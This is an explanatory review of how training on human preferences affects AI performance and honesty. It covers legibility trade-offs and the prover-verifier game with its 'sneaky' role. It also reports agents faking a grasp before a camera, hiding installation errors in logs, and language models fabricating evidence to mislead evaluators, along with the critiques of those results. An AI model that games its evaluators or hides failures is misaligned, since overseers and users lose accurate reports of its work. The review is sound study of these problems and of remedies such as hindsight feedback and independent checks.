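$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

Training added this reward directly to the others. If a correct answer earns 1, reasoning with a fifth of its words in the wrong language loses 0.2. Mixing languages this much raises the expected total reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points, similar to the 29 points in the earlier example.

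DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward and found that it slightly lowered performance. The company kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The comparison is a fairly clean measurement of how much one readability rule lowers performance, but DeepSeek designed the rule itself rather than deriving it from evaluators' comparisons of chains of reasoning. A reward model trained on such comparisons might also have rewarded other things, such as brevity or a confident tone.

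DeepSeek also argues more generally that making models copy human reasoning limits them to what people can demonstrate and keeps them from finding better, non-human ways to reason. R1-Zero's results show that a model can learn to reason well without human examples, but not that its odd habits, such as mixing languages, made it more accurate. R1 itself first learned from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

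#### Training for solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a larger loss. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

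The researchers then tried to keep the solutions checkable by alternately training two models. The *prover* writes solutions. The *verifier*, whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, the verifier learns from the sneaky solutions, so the same trick no longer works.

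By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's. But the prover's accuracy had improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60% for the prover and 80% for training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

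Part of it probably comes from the way they set the reward. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V'>0\\ -V' & \text{if it is wrong and } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A correct solution that is less convincing than average therefore loses 1, while a wrong one with $V'=0.5$ loses only 0.5. The researchers chose this formula, which puts convincing the verifier first, because training went worse with one that put correctness first. They didn't test the solutions from that other formula on people. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one network, which may be why the helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round.

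Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the conflict, because they trained the model to make its working readable rather than training a second model to explain the result. The experiment also covers only one set of fairly easy problems, and it measures how well people can check a solution, not which solution they prefer. If evaluators preferred short or familiar-looking solutions, what is lost might be different, and checking might be no easier.

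#### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach. They trained a small language model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then learned to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it, without changing the answer. They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
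| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator rewriting the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost nothing was lost. The 35-point gap between the solver and the single model is much larger than in the earlier study. Kim and Lee suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its checkable solution. They observed that solutions generally became shorter and better structured after translation, but they did not test whether people find them easier to check.

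This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to give up accuracy to produce an answer another model can check. It is less useful for learning how the model found the answer, since the translator can write a valid proof that has little to do with the solver's reasoning. The method also requires something that can be explained in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify. A robot's gait may be similar, and a person who has read an explanation of an odd gait still has to be around the robot as it walks.

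When DeepSeek trained R1 for helpfulness, it had the reward model score only the final summary that the user reads, so that preferences would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. It judged harmlessness on both the summary and the reasoning, because harmful content could appear in either.

### When human preferences help

Human preferences can also raise performance, as they did for the Ant and in Enduro, where evaluators rewarded progress that the task measure did not capture. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people's choices led to lower scores than a program's choices on most of the five tasks, but to higher scores than no feedback on all of them. A program that uses the true score is a demanding standard, and for many tasks no such program exists.

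OpenAI wrote in 2017 that an agent trained on human preferences can be only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks right. That intuition helps while the agent is still falling over, but it holds the agent back once the agent could do better than the evaluator can imagine.

When Ma and colleagues started GPT-4 from a human-written reward function, the final result on every task they tried was better than either the human function or the one GPT-4 wrote unaided. They suggest that people are good at knowing what matters in a task, such as an object's position, but less good at turning it into a reward. Some of GPT-4's best functions tended to give high rewards where the human ones gave low rewards. If people have a task measure they trust, they can therefore contribute their knowledge at the start and then use that measure to choose between strategies.

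### Whether people come to accept unfamiliar strategies

People often come to accept strange strategies. Go professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, and Lanctot cites research by Shin and colleagues (2023) which found that ideas from such programs have improved human play. Dharna and colleagues add that newer models can explain their moves in English, which may speed up that acceptance.

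In Go and poker, people accepted unfamiliar strategies after seeing them win, but the programs had already learned those strategies from a reward for winning. If human approval had been the reward from the start, the strategies might never have become good enough to persuade anyone. Developers who want to rely on later acceptance therefore have to let the agent practise strategies that evaluators don't yet like, then show them the results. Even results may not be enough, since the three Hanabi players who scored far more with the unconventional partner still preferred the other one.

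### When the loss is worth paying

A lower score can also be worth accepting in exchange for another benefit. Training with MONA sacrifices some measured reward so that an overseer can see the value of each step, and DeepSeek gave up a little accuracy for readable reasoning. A slower humanoid robot that is less likely to fall might well be better for a home.

Sometimes a strategy only seems better because the measure of success leaves out the point of the task. In the 2024 preprint *ICPL*, Yu and colleagues report asking volunteers to teach a humanoid to "jump like a real human". In the first round, one robot got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. The volunteer passed it over for one that tried to jump with both legs and never left the ground. Measured by height, this was a mistake. By the fifth and sixth rounds, however, the robot was bending both legs and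 lowering its body before it jumped, which was the kind of jump the task asked for. When 20 other people compared the final result with that of a robot trained without feedback, 17 preferred the volunteer's.

People may also care about more than the average result. Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, tended to play Germany as a naval power. This worked very well, although it left Germany's western border open to France, something experienced players would normally avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related agent, adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas but not this opening. He suspects it would improve his average results, but he doesn't want to risk throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. An agent trained to maximise its average reward would take the risk. An evaluator who shares Zijlstra's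 attitude would choose the safer opening and get what they wanted, even though the agent's average score would be lower.

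## Behaviour that only looks successful

An evaluator can knowingly trade some success for safety or readability only if they can tell which attempts succeed. If they can't, some of the attempts that look successful to them are failures, and a preference that would be harmless among real successes can lead them to pick a failure.

Suppose a robot can either grasp a ball or place its hand so that it only appears on screen to be grasping it. Evaluators prefer the fake grasp 60% of the time because the hand shakes less. As with the tidy backflip, if the starting policy does both equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy fakes 98% of its grasps. If evaluators could see the difference and chose the real grasp 95% of the time, the best policy would almost never fake one.

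Training can favour a fake grasp even if evaluators have no preference between it and a real one. Suppose a real grasp succeeds in 70% of attempts, while the fake looks like a grasp in 95%. If the reward model gives 2.94 more for an apparent grasp than for an obvious miss, the fake receives $0.25\times2.94=0.735$ more on average, and the best policy uses it more than 99.9% of the time. Faking is often easier than doing the task, so the problem may arise this way more often than from evaluators preferring the fake.

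### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI reports that in the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and couldn't judge depth well enough to notice, so the failed grasp looked as successful as a real one. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth, and report that this dealt with the problem.

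OpenAI gives no figures for how often the robot faked a grasp or how well it grasped objects after the repair. Dharna and colleagues include the case in their 2026 collection, and although much of the collection is new first-hand accounts, their source for this case is the 2017 announcement. The case shows that the failure can happen with real evaluators, but it does not show how common the failure is or that the robot intended to deceive anyone. Training reinforced movements that the reward model scored highly, and a hand in the right part of the picture was enough to get a high score.

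### A theory of what evaluators can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training favours when evaluators see only part of what happens. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of an attempt $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the evaluator observes of it. Several different attempts may look the same, so the evaluator has a belief $B$ about which of them took place. The attempt then appears to be worth the average over that belief:

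$$G_{\rm obs}(s)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so with enough comparisons it learns $G_{\rm obs}$ instead of $G$. The evaluator can be wrong about an attempt in two directions:

$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\rm obs}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\rm obs}(s)\big)$$

$E^+$ is how much the evaluator overestimates the attempt, and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

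- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy looks better than the best policy and also makes evaluators overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy makes evaluators underestimate it less, but achieves less than the best policy.

They prove that if a given situation always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best is not actually the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures.

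In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a program that needs it. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the driver and stopping is worth 1. If the agent goes on and the second installation works, the total is 11. If the second installation fails, the total is −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent hides it. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

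Suppose the installation works half the time and the evaluator thinks the two explanations of a short log are equally likely. The evaluator then values a short log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding errors appears to be worth $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-2)=4.5$, but it is really worth $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-5)=3$. In the right-hand half of the table, the installation works 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks a short log is 90% likely to hide a failure.

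| What the agent does | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Goes on and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Goes on and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

To the trusting evaluator, hiding errors looks best even though reporting them is better. This is called deceptive inflation. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks too much like a cover-up. Training instead favours going on to an installation that will probably fail, because its log proves that the agent has hidden nothing. This is called overjustification. In another example, an evaluator dislikes long logs but distrusts short ones, and training favours the long logs.

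Telling evaluators to be more suspicious is therefore not a general solution. In the first case it works once they put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, but in the second case the same suspicion causes the problem. The examples are tiny and use simulated evaluators, so they explain the direction of training's effect but not its size in practice.

### Answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people had determined the correct answers with no time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, which counted as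 correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

Human evaluators then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. For programming, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

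The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, a general one based on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's judgements of arguments for answers. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how evaluators work. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, higher than the 0.49 for true correctness and almost as high as the 0.63 between two people.

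Training made people approve more answers in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed:

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

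*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that draws on these results, gives the change in correctness with the general reward model as −1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't distort the result. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate also rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the set-up.

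The trained models misled people in different ways on the two tasks. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training. People often found the earlier evidence irrelevant or nonsensical, but after training it was more convincing and the model's arguments were more internally consistent. On the programming task, the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on running a few simple tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

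#### The run that rewarded correct answers

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. On question answering, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure. On programming, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

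This comparison is the most useful in the study because the tasks were the same and the reward differed. It suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, taught the models to mislead people. Approval can also be a poor guide to improvement, since a developer who looked only at the change in approval would have chosen the models that had hardly improved over the ones that had improved.

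### How far the result carries over

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up produced much of this effect. They examined the code and found that during training, the question-answering model saw only the first part of each passage, up to 482 tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the passage. Because the question-answering model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, training could reward little except persuasive argument.

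The critics first used the general reward model to reproduce the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The critics then switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and showed the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but truncated the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

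*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software often truncates long inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That is a realistic worry, but their own evaluators had the passage and three minutes to consult it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

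The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF produces an effect this large. It doesn't show that the effect disappears, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how often people would accept those wrong answers. They also didn't test the task-specific reward model. For programming, they found that the system cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

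They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. Their doubt is about training on the judgements of paid evaluators. Together, the two studies fit Lang and colleagues' theory quite well. Training made arguments sound better when the reward reflected only how they sounded, whereas correct answers received higher rewards when the reward model could check the passage.

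Newer measurements show the same pattern, though they use rewards that make the problem likely. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test where the model advised shoppers, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that earned reward only for changing a listener's beliefs. In a test with stubborn listeners, made-up claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. An evaluator who can judge an argument only by whether it convinces them provides a similar reward, though few developers would use one on purpose.

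### Telling real clarity from the impression of it

A preference for clear behaviour is a harmless matter of taste when every option succeeds, but it is useful when clarity exposes failures. Wen and colleagues found that, before training, the model split its programs into well-marked parts, and evaluators could often find the mistake just by reading. But evaluators reject a program when they see a mistake in it, so rewarding approval discourages this kind of clarity whenever the agent can't yet solve the problem. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can still win approval because it seems clear without exposing the mistake.

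Asking evaluators how clear they found an answer won't separate the two. Developers need to know which answers are correct from some other source, then measure how well evaluators judge them before and after training. Here is an invented example in which half of all answers are correct:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall approval | Evaluators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
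| Before training | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| After a harmless change of style | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| After a gain in real clarity | 85% | 20% | 52.5% | 82.5% |
| After a gain in apparent clarity | 85% | 65% | 75% | 60% |

Real clarity makes people accept correct answers more often relative to wrong ones, while apparent clarity makes them accept more of both. Approval rises by 20 points with apparent clarity and falls slightly with real clarity, so training on approval would favour apparent clarity. When a change in style is harmless, evaluators may strongly prefer the new style in direct comparisons, but they are no worse at spotting failures.

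Evaluators should have the same time and tools in both rounds of the test, and shouldn't know which model produced an answer. It also helps to compare the models' wrong answers to the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be on harder questions. The acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers both matter, because evaluators who only became more suspicious would accept fewer of each, even if the answers were no easier to judge.

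By this standard, the arguments in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task only seemed clear. The solutions from the prover-verifier training described earlier did better. Contractors could judge them as accurately as the starting model's solutions, even though the model had become more capable. Nobody has run such a test for most robot experiments, including the elegant backflip. It matters less there because people can easily see whether a robot has landed on its head or its foot.

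### More views and more time

The most direct repair is to give evaluators the information they lack, as the white lines did in the grasping experiment. But someone first has to notice that the behaviour only looks successful, and each repair fills only one gap in what evaluators can see. A second camera would show whether the hand is merely in front of the object, but not whether the grip would hold if the robot lifted it.

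There is less evidence for giving evaluators more time. Programmers in Wen and colleagues' study made more mistakes on the trained model's programs despite spending 18 seconds longer on them, but that difference is small, and the study didn't compare different time limits. Untimed panels established the correct answers to the reading questions, so people can evidently do much better with more time and several opinions, but using panels for every comparison in training would be too expensive. More time also doesn't help if the information evaluators used is lost afterwards. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but the reward model itself couldn't look anything up in the passage.

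Lang and colleagues suggest that if developers know what evaluators can see and what they believe about the rest, the reward model should take this into account when interpreting comparisons. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, this correction led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the comparisons couldn't rule out that evaluators wanted a higher reward for suppressing them. With real people, developers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes, which is much harder than in a simulation.

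### Judging after the outcome

Evaluators could also wait until they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends, while in *hindsight* training, the evaluator first learns whether the chosen product has the feature.

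A language model played both the customer and the evaluator during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while customers' results got worse. One chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and results both improved.

The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. A purchase that lacked the required feature was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product was worth 1.

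| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally at first, so they would have seemed equally successful to an evaluator at that moment. Customers who used the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgement can matter a great deal, at least for decisions whose results are simple and quick to check. However, the evaluators in training were language models, and the outcomes were simulated. Liang and colleagues expect that more complicated situations, with consequences that unfold over many stages, will need other versions of the method.

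Practice alone probably won't teach evaluators to spot misleading answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a preassigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good assistant 38% of the time and the bad one 48% of the time, but the difference was not reliable. These people were seeking advice rather than evaluating a model for training, but evaluators who never learn whether an answer was right lack the same feedback.

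### Checks that don't rely on the evaluator

The run that rewarded true correctness is the clearest evidence for using independent checks. In the programming task, the misleading reward and the better one were both automatic and used tests from the same benchmark, but the misleading reward required a program to pass only two easy tests, while the better one required it to pass all the tests. An automatic check is therefore not enough if it misses the same errors as the evaluator.

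A check that works on one kind of failure may not work on another. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But it did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead evaluators through RLHF.

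Thorough checks can take a lot of work, but they don't have to cover every attempt. Lang and colleagues mention combining many quick judgements based on partial information with a smaller number of laborious ones based on everything that happened. For the grasping robot, a thorough check could be as simple as having it try to lift the object and seeing whether the object leaves the table.
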